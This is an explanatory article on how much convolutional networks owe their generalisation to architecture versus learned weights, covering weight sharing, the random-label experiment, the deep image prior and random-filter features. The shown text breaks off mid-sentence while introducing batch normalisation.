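# Architecture or learned weights: what makes neural networks generalise, and what weight sharing in convolutions changes

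## The question, and what a convolution fixes before training

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Its designers choose the form of the function, called the architecture, and a training procedure then sets the weights. These networks classify photographs, transcribe speech and generate text, and they are useful because they give good answers for inputs that were not in the training examples. Researchers have long asked how much of this success comes from the architecture and how much from the learned weights. The convolutional neural network (CNN), the design behind the rise of image recognition in the 2010s, is a good test case because its designers decide before training that it will apply the same small set of weights at every position of an image. This repetition might account for some of the success that people credit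 to learning, or it might only make learning more effective.

### Networks, training and inductive bias

A network consists of layers of units. Each unit multiplies the outputs of the layer below by a set of weights, adds up the products and a constant (confusingly also called a bias), and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function, the activation function. In the notation of Arbel, Pitas and colleagues (2023), in *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks*, layer $\ell$ computes

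$$h^{(\ell)} = \phi\left(W^{(\ell)} h^{(\ell-1)}\right),$$

where $W^{(\ell)}$ holds the weights and constants, $\phi$ is the activation function and $h^{(0)}$ is the input, for instance the pixel values of an image. The weights and constants are the network's parameters. The architecture is what the designers settle beforehand: the number of layers, which units connect to which, which weights must be equal, and the activation function.

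Training usually starts from random weights. A loss function measures how far the network's outputs are from the correct ones on the training examples, and each training step moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss, $w \leftarrow w - \eta \nabla_w L(w)$, where $\eta$ is the step size. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates that direction from one or a few examples at a time. The learned weights are the values the weights have when training ends. Generalisation is the network's performance on data it was not trained on, which researchers estimate with a held-out test set.

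Training examples alone never determine the correct outputs for other inputs. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, illustrate this with functions that map the whole numbers 0 to 18 to the same range. Suppose the data are $f(4)=4$, $f(8)=8$ and $f(11)=11$. Then $19^{16}$ functions fit the data, and for each possible value at 0, $19^{15}$ of them give that value. The obvious guess, $f(x)=x$, predicts $f(0)=0$, but $f(x)=x+(x-4)(x-8)(x-11)$, computed modulo 19, also fits and predicts $f(0)=9$. A learner that gives every such function equal weight does no better than chance on any new input.

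Tom Mitchell had made the point in 1980, in *The Need for Biases in Learning Generalizations*. A learner whose only criterion is agreement with its examples has no grounds for classifying a case it has not seen. It needs another basis for choosing among the rules that fit, which Mitchell called bias and which is now usually called inductive bias. Past experience can supply one, but deciding what to carry over from old problems to new ones is itself a learning problem, so it needs a bias too. Ebtekar and colleagues show that the same counting applies to this problem.

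A neural network's inductive bias can come from its architecture, its starting weights or its training procedure. Convolution is the clearest example of a bias that comes from the architecture.

### The ingredients of a convolution

A convolutional layer takes a stack of grids, or channels (three for a colour image: red, green and blue), and produces another stack. Write $X_{c,i,j}$ for the value of input channel $c$ at row $i$ and column $j$. The layer computes output channel $o$ as

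$$H_{o,i,j} = \sum_{c}\;\sum_{|a|\le\Delta,\;|b|\le\Delta} K_{o,c,a,b}\, X_{c,\,i+a,\,j+b} \;+\; u_o.$$

The numbers $K_{o,c,a,b}$ for one output channel form a filter, and $u_o$ is that channel's constant. With $\Delta=1$ the filter covers a 3×3 patch. (Mathematicians would call this a cross-correlation, because a true convolution flips the filter first. Since training chooses the filter anyway, nothing depends on the difference.)

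The formula contains two restrictions, locality and weight sharing. The range of $a$ and $b$ is limited, so the output at $(i,j)$ depends only on nearby inputs. The subscripts of $K$ do not include $i$ or $j$, so the same filter applies everywhere. Either restriction can occur without the other. A locally connected network (LCN) keeps the small patches but gives each position its own filter. A network can also share a filter as large as the image, which removes locality.

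*From Fully Connected Layers to Convolutions*, a chapter of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, illustrates the separation with a signal of eight numbers and a layer of eight units. In a fully connected layer, every unit reads every input, so the weights form an 8×8 matrix with 64 free values. Weight sharing makes each weight depend only on the offset between input and output, so each diagonal of the matrix holds a single value and 15 free weights remain. Locality then limits each unit to inputs at most one position away, which sets all but the three central diagonals to zero and leaves 3 free weights.

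What sharing buys is equivariance: when the input shifts, the output shifts with it. Let $T_v$ shift an image by $v=(v_1,v_2)$, and take one channel for brevity. Then

$$[f(T_vX)]_{i,j} = u + \sum_{a,b} K_{a,b}\, X_{i+a-v_1,\; j+b-v_2}$$

$$= [f(X)]_{i-v_1,\; j-v_2} = [T_v f(X)]_{i,j}.$$

The second line follows only because $K$ and $u$ are the same at $(i,j)$ and at $(i-v_1,j-v_2)$. The size of the patch doesn't matter, so locality contributes nothing to equivariance. Conversely, a linear layer must share weights to be exactly shift equivariant. If an image has one bright pixel, the layer's response shows the weights attached to that pixel. If the pixel moves, equivariance requires the same response in the new place, and hence the same weights. Weiler, in *Convolutional networks & translation equivariance*, states the general theorem that linear maps between feature maps must be convolutions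 if they respect translation.

Classification requires invariance, meaning that the label "cat" should stay the same when the cat moves. An equivariant layer alone does not provide this, because its output moves with the cat. Pooling provides it by combining responses from several positions. If the last step averages a channel over all positions, a shift only reorders the terms of the average, so the result does not change. The average also loses the object's location. A classifier that averages over the whole image therefore cannot solve an exercise in the same textbook chapter, in which a digit appears in one of nine cells and the task is to name the cell.

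Real CNNs satisfy these statements only approximately. The proof assumes an unbounded grid, but shifting a real image pushes content at the border out of the frame. Many networks also keep only every second position as they go up the layers, so a one-pixel shift can change which values are kept. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, cites a 2023 measurement by Gruver and colleagues in which trained vision transformers, which have no built-in equivariance constraint, were sometimes more equivariant than CNNs. Sharing weights and behaving equivariantly are therefore different properties of a trained network.

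Locality becomes less restrictive with depth. With 3×3 filters, a unit in the first layer depends on a patch of the image three pixels wide, a unit in the second depends on a patch five pixels wide, and each further layer adds two pixels. Pooling widens the patch faster. After enough layers, a unit can depend on the entire image, though only through a series of local operations.

### Counting the parameters

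Suppose a convolutional layer with 64 output channels and 3×3 filters is applied to a 32×32 colour image, with zeros padded around the edges so that the output is also 32×32. Each filter has $3\times3\times3=27$ weights and one constant, so the layer has $27\times64+64=1{,}792$ parameters. The locally connected version needs a separate set of these parameters at each of the 1,024 positions. A fully connected layer with the same output size connects all 3,072 inputs to all 65,536 outputs.

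| Layer | Locality | Weight sharing | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | yes | yes | 1,792 |
| Shared filter as large as the image's offsets (63×63) | no | yes | 762,112 |
| Locally connected | yes | no | 1,835,008 |
| Fully connected | no | no | 201,392,128 |

The convolution and its locally connected version do the same number of multiplications per image, about 1.77 million, but the convolution reuses the same weights at all 1,024 positions. During training, the gradient of a shared weight is the sum of contributions from every position, while a weight in the locally connected layer gets a contribution from only one. The simplest way sharing could make a learned weight more useful is by providing more evidence about it from each training image. The gain is smaller than a factor of 1,024 because neighbouring patches of a photograph look much alike.

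The designers chose to apply the same filters across the whole image, but the convolution formula doesn't determine the 1,728 filter weights. Depending on those weights, the filters could detect edges, blur the image or do nothing useful. Dive into Deep Learning's *LeNet* chapter trains a small CNN of 1990s design on Fashion-MNIST, a set of greyscale pictures of clothing, and displays the first filters that training produced. Some respond to local brightness and reproduce the garment's silhouette, while others pair bright columns with dark ones and respond along its left or right edge.

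### The random-label experiment

A natural first theory is that a good architecture generalises because it rules out bad solutions. With fewer free parameters, a network has fewer ways to fit the data by accident. Theorems in classical statistical learning theory formalise this idea by showing that if the set of functions a learner can return is limited enough, low training error implies low error on new data.

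Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, tested whether that could account for the image classifiers of the time. They took CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes with 50,000 training images, and replaced every training label with a random one. The images, the networks, the optimiser and its settings stayed as they were. With random labels there is nothing to learn, so any success in training is memorisation. These are their results without data augmentation or weight decay, two common aids to generalisation:

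| Network | Parameters | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception (CNN) | 1,649,402 | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| Small AlexNet (CNN) | 1,387,786 | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Fully connected, three layers of 512 | 1,735,178 | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |

The CNNs memorised the noise almost perfectly. A larger Inception network reached 95.20% training accuracy on more than a million ImageNet photographs with random labels from 1,000 classes, and the small one also fitted images made of random pixels. Convolutional structure evidently does not prevent networks of this size from memorising. The architecture can represent the same functions whether the labels are true or random, yet test accuracy is 85.75% with true labels and at chance with random ones. Limits on what the architecture can represent therefore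 cannot alone explain why the network generalises when trained on true labels.

The same table is also evidence that architecture matters. All three networks can fit anything and have between one and two million parameters, yet on true labels their test accuracy differs by up to 33 percentage points. Part of that gap has other causes. The Inception network used a higher learning rate than the other two, and it rescales its internal values during training through batch normalisation. Removing batch normalisation lowered its accuracy by nearly four points. AlexNet and the fully connected network are a closer match because they used the same learning rate and no batch normalisation, and AlexNet, which is convolutional, still leads by almost 24 points with fewer parameters. But AlexNet combines locality, weight sharing and pooling, so the comparison cannot show which of them produced the lead.

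How can an architecture help if it excludes so little? Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, use an older distinction between a restriction bias, which removes functions from consideration, and a preference bias, which ranks the functions that remain. The random-label result defeats explanations that rely on restriction alone. It leaves preference open, and Wilson argues that preference was always the better account. His argument rests on a standard bound. Fix a probability $P(h)$ for every function $h$ before looking at the data. Then with probability at least $1-\delta$, for all $h$ at once,

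$$\text{true error}(h) \le \text{training error}(h) + \sqrt{\frac{\log\frac{1}{P(h)}+\log\frac{1}{\delta}}{2n}},$$

where $n$ is the number of training examples. The size of the whole set of functions does not appear. Suppose a function with $P(h)=2^{-10{,}000}$ fits 50,000 true labels perfectly: the bound on its error is about 26%. For random labels in ten classes no choice of $P$ helps. The functions that match $n$ random labels share, on average, $10^{-n}$ of the total probability, so the square root typically comes to at least 1.07, and a guarantee of at most 107% error is no guarantee. One learner can therefore have a good bound on real labels and none on noise. Wilson also reproduced the CIFAR-10 pattern with a Gaussian process, a much older statistical model, which likewise fitted noisy labels perfectly and still generalised reasonably well.

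This removes the paradox, but the bound is small only if $P$ already favours functions that happen to suit photographs, and the mathematics does not explain why a given network should have that preference. Sterkenburg and colleagues make a similar objection to accounts that only call the preferred functions "simple". It is also unsettled where the preference comes from. Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, prove that even weights drawn at random from all those that fit the data can generalise, provided a smaller network could explain the data. An architecture can thus have a preference of its own, because some functions correspond to many more weight settings than others. This makes it too simple to say, as is common, that the architecture fixes the set of available functions and the optimiser picks one of them.

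### Why the contributions need not add up

We can say whether the architecture or the learned weights matter more only once we specify what is removed, what replaces it, the task, and the amount of data.

Convolution can help or hurt accuracy, depending on the task. In the Fashion-MNIST example, the small CNN reaches about 89.7% accuracy on held-out images, against roughly 87% for a fully connected network with more than three times as many parameters. The textbook then applies one fixed random reordering to the pixels of every image and retrains. This makes no difference to a fully connected network, because the reordering only relabels its inputs. The CNN falls to 85.3%, with the same architecture, optimiser and number of examples, because neighbouring pixels no longer belong together. It had been nearly three points more accurate than the fully connected network and is now one or two points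 less accurate.

The contributions of architecture and learned weights may not be separable even on a single task. Here is an invented example, with accuracies in per cent. "Random" means the network's internal weights keep their starting values and only a readout, a simple final classifier, is trained.

| | Weights random | Weights trained |
|---|---|---|
| Structure absent | 40 | 55 |
| Structure present | 60 | 90 |

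The bottom-right cell is 50 points higher than the top-left. In this table, structure makes training more productive, raising its gain from 15 points to 30. Training likewise raises the gain from structure from 20 points to 35. Removing one thing at a time from the full network therefore gives losses of 30 and 35, which add up to 65, while adding one thing at a time to nothing gives gains of 15 and 20, which add up to 35. Both sets of measurements are correct, but each sum differs from 50 by the interaction, the $90-60-55+40=15$ points that appear only when structure and training occur together.

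If many more examples raised the trained network without the structure from 55 to 85, and the other cells stayed the same, the interaction would be $-15$. The structure would still add 20 points without training but only 5 with it, so structure and training would be partial substitutes. This conclusion depends on the scale, however. The structure would cut errors from 60 to 40 in the random column and from 15 to 10 in the trained one. Both are reductions by a factor of 1.5, so there would be no interaction when the effect is measured as a ratio of errors.

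Real measurements can look like the second case. *Teasing Apart Architecture and Initial Weights as Sources of Inductive Bias* (Bencomo, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) compared architectures starting from random weights and from weights prepared by meta-learning, which tunes the starting weights over many related tasks so that a new task needs few examples. In one experiment, the networks had to infer a rule about simple coloured shapes from five labelled pictures. From random weights, the CNN scored 71.7% and the fully connected network 63.5%. From meta-learned weights, they scored 84.2% and 82.3%. The CNN's advantage shrank from 8.2 points to 1.9, so experience stored in the starting weights had replaced most of what the architecture supplied. The tasks used for meta-learning closely resembled the test tasks, which is the most favourable condition for such a replacement. All the architectures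 in the study did badly on tasks far from those used for meta-learning.

Some experimenters keep a network's structure but remove the training. They leave the weights at random values and test what the network can still do, such as restore a damaged photograph or supply features for a readout. Others remove only part of the training. *Rethinking the Role of Spatial Mixing* (2025) reports that classification accuracy stays almost the same when the filters that combine neighbouring positions remain random and training adjusts only how channels combine. All these experiments still involve a design choice, because the experimenter has to pick the distribution from which the random weights are drawn.

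Others remove structure and keep the training, as work on networks for handwritten digits did in 1989. They untie the weights, or widen the patches until locality is gone, and train again. Changing only one thing is difficult in these experiments. *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization* (2026) leaves architecture out of its experiments for this reason, calling controlled comparison "delicate", and *Language Models Can Benefit from Domain-Specific Inductive Biases* (2026) notes that the field lacks descriptors for comparing architectures without running them. In the 32×32 example, untying the filters keeps every connection but multiplies the number of parameters by 1,024. To hold that number constant, an experimenter must also change the network's width or its connections.

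## Restoring one image with an untrained network

Many different undamaged images could explain the same damaged one. A noisy photograph could be an accurate picture of a speckled scene, and infinitely many large images shrink to the same small one. Any restoration method therefore needs a preference among the candidates, called an image prior. By 2018 the best methods got this prior by training CNNs on large collections of photographs. *Deep Image Prior* (Ulyanov, Vedaldi and Lempitsky, 2018) used the same kind of CNN but used no images other than the one being restored.

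### Fitting the weights to a single image

The network is a generator, a CNN that outputs an image. It computes $x=f_\theta(z)$, where $z$ is an input array and $\theta$ is all the weights. Normally, training fixes $\theta$, and different inputs then give different images. Ulyanov and colleagues instead filled $z$ with random numbers and held it constant, so that each setting of the weights gives one image, and they searched for a good image by adjusting the weights.

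To remove noise from an image $x_0$, they gave the weights random starting values and used gradient descent to reduce the squared difference between the output and the noisy image:

$$\min_\theta \lVert f_\theta(z)-x_0\rVert^2.$$

After 1,800 steps they stopped and took the current output as the restored image. Stopping early is essential because the perfect solution to this minimisation problem is the noisy image itself. The default network had two million parameters, while a 512×512-pixel colour image has 786,432 values, so the network had ample capacity to reproduce the noise.

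Other kinds of damage need only a different loss. For inpainting, which fills in missing pixels, a mask $m$ equals 1 at the known pixels and 0 at the missing ones, and the loss ignores whatever the mask sets to zero:

$$\min_\theta \lVert (f_\theta(z)-x_0)\odot m\rVert^2.$$

For super-resolution, which enlarges an image, the output has the larger size and a fixed operation $d$ shrinks it before the comparison:

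$$\min_\theta \lVert d(f_\theta(z))-x_0\rVert^2.$$

If someone minimised the inpainting loss by adjusting pixels directly, the missing pixels would keep their starting values, because they do not appear in the loss. In the generator, the same filters produce the known and the missing pixels, so each step that improves the known ones also changes the missing ones.

The usual network has an hourglass shape. Five stages of convolutions reduce the resolution, and five more stages restore it by upsampling, which enlarges a grid by computing values at the new positions from their neighbours. Bilinear upsampling, the common kind, uses weighted averages. Its filter is fixed, which matters a great deal.

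### Natural images fit faster than noise

Stopping early helps only if the network reproduces the photograph before it reproduces the noise. To check whether it does, Ulyanov and colleagues fitted a network to each of four images: a natural photograph, the same photograph with noise added, the photograph with its pixels in random order, and pure noise. They recorded the error after each step. The error fell much faster for the photograph and its noisy copy than for the scrambled photograph and the pure noise, although with enough steps the network could fit almost any image.

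The scrambled photograph is the most informative of the four because it contains exactly the same pixel values as the original. Differences in brightness or colour range cannot explain the difference in speed, so it must come from the arrangement of the pixels. In another example, the target was a heavily compressed JPEG. After 2,400 steps, the network had reproduced most of the picture without the halos and blocky artefacts of the compression, but after 50,000 steps it had reproduced the artefacts too.

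As with random labels in classification, the network can represent both meaningless and meaningful targets, so the architecture contributes a preference for the meaningful ones. The 2018 paper nevertheless described the prior as a restriction, with no penalty for images the network can produce and an infinite penalty for all others. Taken literally, that restriction excludes almost nothing. In a longer version of the paper, published in 2020, Ulyanov and colleagues added the condition that the weights stay fairly close to their random starting values. In *Denoising and Regularization via Exploiting the Structural Bias of Convolutional Generators* (2019), Heckel and Soltanolkotabi measured how far the weights of a related network moved from their starting values. The weights had to change a lot to fit noise, but only slightly to fit a standard medical test image.

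### What "untrained" means here

"Untrained" means only that the network is not fitted to any image other than the one being restored. Gradient descent still changes its random starting weights thousands of times. The architecture determines how the output changes when the weights change, and gradient descent determines which changes come first. The method's success is therefore evidence about the combination of architecture and gradient descent.

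Some of the bias is visible before any fitting, because generators with random weights already produce patterns with spatial structure, whose scale depends on the depth of the network. But the experimenters chose the depth, the number of steps and the learning rate, and the result was sensitive to the learning rate when filling large holes. Choosing such settings by looking at restored photographs brings in a little information from those photographs, though far less than a training set would.

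### How good the restorations are

The usual score is the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), in decibels. For pixel values between 0 and 1 it equals $10\log_{10}(1/\text{MSE})$, where MSE is the mean squared error against the clean image, so three more decibels mean about half the error. The 2020 paper gives these averages for super-resolution on two small standard sets of images, Set5 and Set14:

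| Method | Training set | 4×, Set5 | 4×, Set14 | 8×, Set5 | 8×, Set14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjusting pixels directly | no | 26.56 | 24.93 | 23.45 | 22.56 |
| Bicubic interpolation | no | 28.44 | 26.05 | 24.37 | 23.09 |
| Total variation (favours uniform regions) | no | 28.85 | 26.42 | 24.87 | 23.48 |
| Deep image prior | no | 29.89 | 27.00 | 25.88 | 24.15 |
| LapSRN (CNN) | yes | 31.58 | 28.13 | 26.10 | 24.35 |
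| SRResNet (CNN) | yes | 32.10 | 28.53 | – | – |

Ulyanov and colleagues judged by eye that their method closes most of the gap between untrained methods and the best trained CNNs. Measured by scores, it closes only about 40% of the gap between bicubic interpolation and SRResNet at fourfold enlargement, but about 85% of the gap between bicubic interpolation and LapSRN at eightfold. Even within super-resolution, how much a training set adds to the network's structure depends on the task.

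In a denoising test on nine colour images with artificial noise, the deep image prior scored 29.22 dB. Averaging the outputs of the last steps raised this to 30.43, and also averaging over two runs raised it to 31.00. CBM3D, a hand-designed method that finds similar patches within the noisy image and processes them jointly, scored 31.42. Non-local means, an older hand-designed method that also relies on similar patches, scored 30.26. For inpainting with half the pixels missing, the deep image prior beat a method based on convolutional sparse coding on all eleven test images.

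The 2020 paper also compared architectures on a benchmark of photographs with real camera noise. The hourglass network scored 41.95 dB, a standard U-Net 35.05 and a ResNet 31.95. All three are convolutional and share weights across positions, so something else in their structure must explain the ten-decibel spread. Ulyanov and colleagues suspected the skip connections, which pass early layers' outputs directly to later ones. They thought the U-Net fits the target too fast because its skip connections are so wide, while the ResNet fits too slowly because it lacks them.

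### Which part of the structure does the work

Experiments suggest that an untrained network can restore an image because of the fixed averaging in its upsampling, rather than because of weight sharing. Ulyanov and colleagues had earlier speculated that weight sharing helps because applying the same filters everywhere makes different parts of the output resemble one another, as different parts of a natural image often do.

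Heckel and Hand (2018), in *Deep Decoder*, stripped the generator down. They kept only the half that enlarges the image and removed every learned filter that reads more than one pixel. Write the channels at layer $i$ as a matrix $B_i$ with one row per position and one column per channel. Each layer then computes

$$B_{i+1}=\mathrm{norm}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(U_iB_iC_i)\big).$$

The learned matrix $C_i$ mixes the channels at each position, and the fixed matrix $U_i$ performs bilinear upsampling. ReLU replaces negative values with zero, and the normalisation rescales each channel. The deep decoder still shares weights, because the same 1×1 filter $C_i$ applies at every position, although the paper's subtitle describes such networks as "non-convolutional". It has no learned connections between neighbouring pixels, and only the upsampling links them.

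Without upsampling, sharing 1×1 weights across positions gives no preference for photographs over their scrambled copies. If every $U_i$ is the identity matrix, each output pixel depends only on its own row of the random input (apart from the rescaling, which treats all positions alike), so reordering the input rows reorders the output pixels in the same way. If some weights reproduce a photograph, the same weights with a reordered input therefore reproduce the scrambled photograph equally well. Since the input is random, neither order is more natural than the other.

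The standard deep decoder is also small. With 64 channels, it has 25,536 parameters and outputs 786,432 values, so it has too few parameters to reproduce much noise. For a version with one layer, $k$ channels, $n_0$ input positions and $n$ output pixels, Heckel and Hand proved that the network can, with high probability, fit at most a fraction $20k^2\log(n_0)/n$ of the noise energy, provided $k^2\log(n_0)/n$ is at most 1/32. Because its size limits how much noise it can fit, the small network does not depend on early stopping. They also tried learned 3×3 filters, reducing the channels to 22 to keep the number of parameters the same, but the 1×1 version reproduced images about 1 dB more accurately.

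Heckel and Soltanolkotabi then returned to networks large enough to fit anything and compared four five-layer designs. The first used bilinear upsampling with 1×1 filters, and the second applied the same fixed averaging filter without enlarging the grid. The other two used learned spatial filters, as ordinary CNNs do. Networks with a fixed averaging filter fitted the medical test image in less than a tenth as many steps as they needed to fit noise. With learned filters the difference was smaller, and it almost disappeared in networks with many more parameters than output values. All four designs share weights across positions, so sharing alone cannot produce the large difference seen with fixed filters. The second design also shows that the averaging matters, rather than the change of resolution. The original deep image prior contains both learned filters and fixed upsampling, and its results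 got worse when Ulyanov and colleagues replaced the fixed upsampling with learned upsampling.

The mathematics explains why averaging has this effect. For very wide networks, the output changes almost linearly with the weights during fitting. One can then split the error into independent components, and after $\tau$ steps with step size $\eta$ the fraction of component $i$ that remains is

$$(1-\eta\sigma_i^2)^\tau.$$

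For a two-layer generator, Heckel and Soltanolkotabi showed that the components are approximately sine and cosine waves across the image, and that the fixed filter determines the numbers $\sigma_i$. An averaging filter suppresses rapid waves, so $\sigma_i$ is large for slow waves and small for rapid ones. Suppose $\eta\sigma_i^2$ is 0.05 for a slow wave and 0.0005 for a rapid one. After 100 steps, the network has fitted 99.4% of the slow wave and 4.9% of the rapid one. After 10,000 steps, it has fitted over 99% of both. Most of a natural image's energy is in slow waves, while random noise has equal energy at all frequencies, so at 100 steps the output contains most of the image and little of the noise. If the clean signal consists of only the $p$ slowest of $n$ waves, they proved that stopping at the right time leaves a squared error of roughly $p/n$ times the noise energy, up to a constant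 factor.

The theorem requires an enormous number of channels. With so many, the product of the random input and the shared 1×1 weights can be any matrix, so Heckel and Soltanolkotabi simplify the problem by optimising a separate coefficient for each position and channel. The guarantee holds even though the weights that gradient descent adjusts are no longer shared. The only sharing left is in the fixed averaging filter, which is the same at every position.

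A checkerboard of single pixels alternating between 0 and 1 is extremely repetitive, but Heckel and Soltanolkotabi found that the network fits it as slowly as noise. The network therefore favours smoothness rather than self-similarity. The deep decoder's restorations show the same preference. On a noisy portrait of an astronaut, the version with 128 channels raised the score from 20.6 to 29.8 dB, but on a zebra only from 21.3 to 22.5 dB. The deep image prior, which also has learned spatial filters, did worse on the astronaut (26.1 dB) and better on the zebra (24.8 dB).

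### The images a random network produces

Cheng, Gadelha and colleagues (2019), in *A Bayesian Perspective on the Deep Image Prior*, began before any fitting, with the images that random weights produce. They proved that as the number of channels grows, the output approaches a Gaussian process. The values at any set of positions then follow a joint normal distribution, and a covariance function $K(r)$ describes how strongly two pixels at offset $r$ vary together. For one common type of activation function, a pair of convolutional layers changes the covariance as follows:

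$$K_{\text{out}}(r)=\frac{2}{\pi}\arcsin\frac{K_{\text{in}}(r)}{K_{\text{in}}(0)}.$$

The random input has $K_{\text{in}}(r)=0$ for any two different positions, so $K_{\text{out}}(r)$ is zero there as well. With ReLU the formula gives a positive correlation, but the same one at every distance. Convolutions with random weights thus create no smoothness in this limit, even though they are local and share their weights. In simulations with an hourglass network, upsampling did produce long-range correlations from the same kind of input. (Bilinear upsampling does not exactly satisfy the theorem's assumption that the statistics are the same at every position, so for such networks the theory is approximate.)

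Cheng and colleagues also filled in missing pixels of a 64×64 image with the Gaussian process alone. As they increased the channels of a small deep image prior from 16 to 512, its score approached that of the Gaussian process. To this extent, the deep image prior resembles classical statistical interpolation with an unusually good covariance function. It remained unclear whether the match holds for deeper networks. Exact computation with the Gaussian process is also impractical for large images, because a 500×500 image would need 233 GB of memory.

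The Bayesian view also suggests a way to avoid early stopping. Cheng and colleagues added random noise to every weight update and averaged the outputs over thousands of steps, instead of following gradient descent to a single solution. On the nine denoising images, this scored 30.81 dB and did not deteriorate with further steps. Their best version with early stopping scored 30.33 dB, even though they had chosen its stopping point by comparison with the clean images. So the preference for smooth images does not depend on stopping gradient descent at the right moment, since it also appears when outputs are averaged over many plausible weight settings.

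### Limits, and the method's place in 2025 and 2026

Overfitting is still the main practical difficulty. Alkhouri, Bell and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Untrained Deep Models for Inverse Problems*, fitted the same network, with identical starting weights, to four noisy photographs of cats. The best stopping point differed between photographs, and a user without the clean image cannot tell when it has passed. In magnetic resonance imaging (MRI), a fast scan also leaves some frequencies unmeasured, and prolonged fitting eventually fills them with spurious content. Researchers are still working on the stopping problem, for example in *A Principled Self-Referenced Early Stopping Approach for Deep Image Prior* (2026). The method is also slow because each image needs its own optimisation, which took several minutes in the original work.

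A more fundamental limit is that the deep image prior contains no information about objects. It fills a large missing region by extending the surrounding texture. That can work well for a wall or foliage, but Ulyanov and colleagues did not expect it to work for a face, because nothing in the architecture specifies where eyes belong. They also conceded that a network trained for a particular application would work better and much faster.

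Pretrained generative models can now also repair many kinds of damage without examples of each, which was one of the method's attractions. *Restora-Flow* (2025), like related work, applies one pretrained image generator to several restoration tasks without pairs of damaged and clean images. *Harnessing Diffusion-Yielded Score Priors for Image Restoration* (2025) calls a pretrained diffusion model "already remarkably close to an ideal image restoration model". Because such models have learned from large collections of photographs, they can supply realistic detail that a preference for smoothness cannot.

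Untrained networks are still used where large collections of training images do not exist, especially in medical and scientific imaging. Alkhouri and colleagues cite MRI experiments in which variants of the deep image prior reconstructed images better than pretrained generative models. *Revolutionizing Diffusion MRI Microstructure Mapping via Global Inversion* (2026), which concerns the diffusion of water in tissue, not diffusion models, uses untrained networks partly because they need no training data. *Net2Net* (2025) combines an untrained network with a pretrained one to remove noise from real photographs.

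## Recognising objects with random filters

A preference for smooth images helps to restore a photograph but isn't enough to recognise an object, which requires a network to respond similarly to different views of the same object and differently to different objects. Researchers have tested how far random filters can supply such responses by freezing the filters and training little or nothing besides a readout. The frozen filters keep their initial values, whereas in the deep image prior gradient descent changes every weight.

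### Small networks with a trained readout

In *On Random Weights and Unsupervised Feature Learning* (2011), Saxe, Koh and colleagues set out to explain a puzzling result that Kevin Jarrett and colleagues had published in 2009. Jarrett's network had one convolutional layer followed by pooling, and a linear classifier used the pooled responses. On Caltech-101, a set of photographs of objects in 101 categories, the network averaged 53% accuracy with random filters. Training the filters, first without labels and then with them, raised accuracy only to 54.2%.

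Part of the explanation may be the small amount of labelled data, since the usual test on Caltech-101 allows about 30 labelled images per category for training. Pre-training without labels may also have added little. In *What is the Best Feature Learning Procedure in Hierarchical Recognition Architectures?*, a manuscript from 2011, Jarrett, Kvukcuoglu and colleagues (2016) point to results suggesting that such pre-training improves little on purely supervised training when the network has suitable nonlinearities.

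Saxe and colleagues repeated the comparison with 11 architectures on greyscale versions of CIFAR-10 and of NORB, a set of photographs of toys from many angles and under different lighting. Training improved every architecture. On CIFAR-10, the best trained network scored 59.5% and the best random one 53.2%. But many of these small trained networks did worse than a random network with a better choice of filter size, pooling size and spacing between filter positions.

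On the original NORB images, a network with random filters reached 95.2% accuracy, while a trained network of similar design reached 96.1%. The comparison favours the random network, which had 48 channels to the trained network's 16. The trained network also shared its weights less fully.

### Why a random filter can be useful

Saxe and colleagues analysed a unit that applies one filter $f$ at every position of a region $x$, squares the responses and adds them up:

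$$p(x)=\sum_{i,j}(f*x)_{i,j}^2.$$

Suppose that the filter wraps around at the region's edges. The Fourier transform describes an image as a sum of waves, and it turns convolution into multiplication. It also preserves sums of squares, so with suitable scaling

$$p(x)=\sum_{\omega}|F(\omega)|^2\,|X(\omega)|^2,$$

where $F(\omega)$ and $X(\omega)$ are the amplitudes of wave $\omega$ in the filter and in the region. Shifting the region's content changes the phases of the waves but not the magnitudes $|X(\omega)|$, so the response stays the same. The unit is therefore translation-invariant. It is also frequency-selective. Among inputs with equal total energy, the largest response goes to the one with all its energy in the wave where $|F(\omega)|$ is greatest. Even a filter of pure noise has such a wave, so the unit's best input is a regular pattern of stripes.

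A single random filter is only weakly selective, because its strongest wave typically has just a few times the average energy. But different random filters weight the waves differently, so a large bank of them gives the readout many different summaries of which waves are present in each region, though not their exact positions. These summaries provide useful information about texture and shape, even though the filters are untrained.

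For filters that do not wrap around, as in real networks, Saxe and colleagues proved that some pattern of stripes comes within $4k^3\lVert f\rVert^2/n$ of the largest possible response, for a $k\times k$ filter, an $n\times n$ region and inputs of unit energy. No such input can produce a response above $k^2\lVert f\rVert^2$, so the theorem excludes nothing unless $n$ is greater than $4k$. Their own illustration, with 6×6 filters on 20×20 regions, does not meet that condition. For small regions, the better evidence comes from Jarrett's group, which had searched for the best inputs by gradient descent and often found stripes.

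The argument depends on weight sharing. If every position has its own random filter, the sum of squares no longer separates into waves. The differences between the filters partly average out, and the total becomes closer to a measure of the region's overall contrast. Saxe and colleagues tested this by giving each position a different random filter and changing nothing else. Accuracy fell by an average of 3.8 percentage points on greyscale NORB and 1.5 points on greyscale CIFAR-10. The networks without sharing still clearly outperformed a standard classifier applied to raw pixels.

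This measurement isolates one effect of weight sharing unusually cleanly. Because the filters were untrained, sharing could help only through the form of the responses, not by giving each filter weight more training data. The benefit was small but real.

### Training two numbers per channel

Random filters with a trained readout do far worse on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. In *Training BatchNorm and Only BatchNorm*, Frankle, Schwab and Morcos (2020) trained only the output layer of a ResNet-200 with random weights. This is a 200-layer CNN in which blocks of layers add their output to a copy of their input. The true class was among the network's five best guesses for 2.7% of images (top-5 accuracy, a common measure on ImageNet), compared with 0.5% for random guessing.

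Their main experiment instead trained the scales and shifts of batch normalisation. This operation first standardises each channel, using its mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ over a batch of images, and then applies two adjustable numbers:

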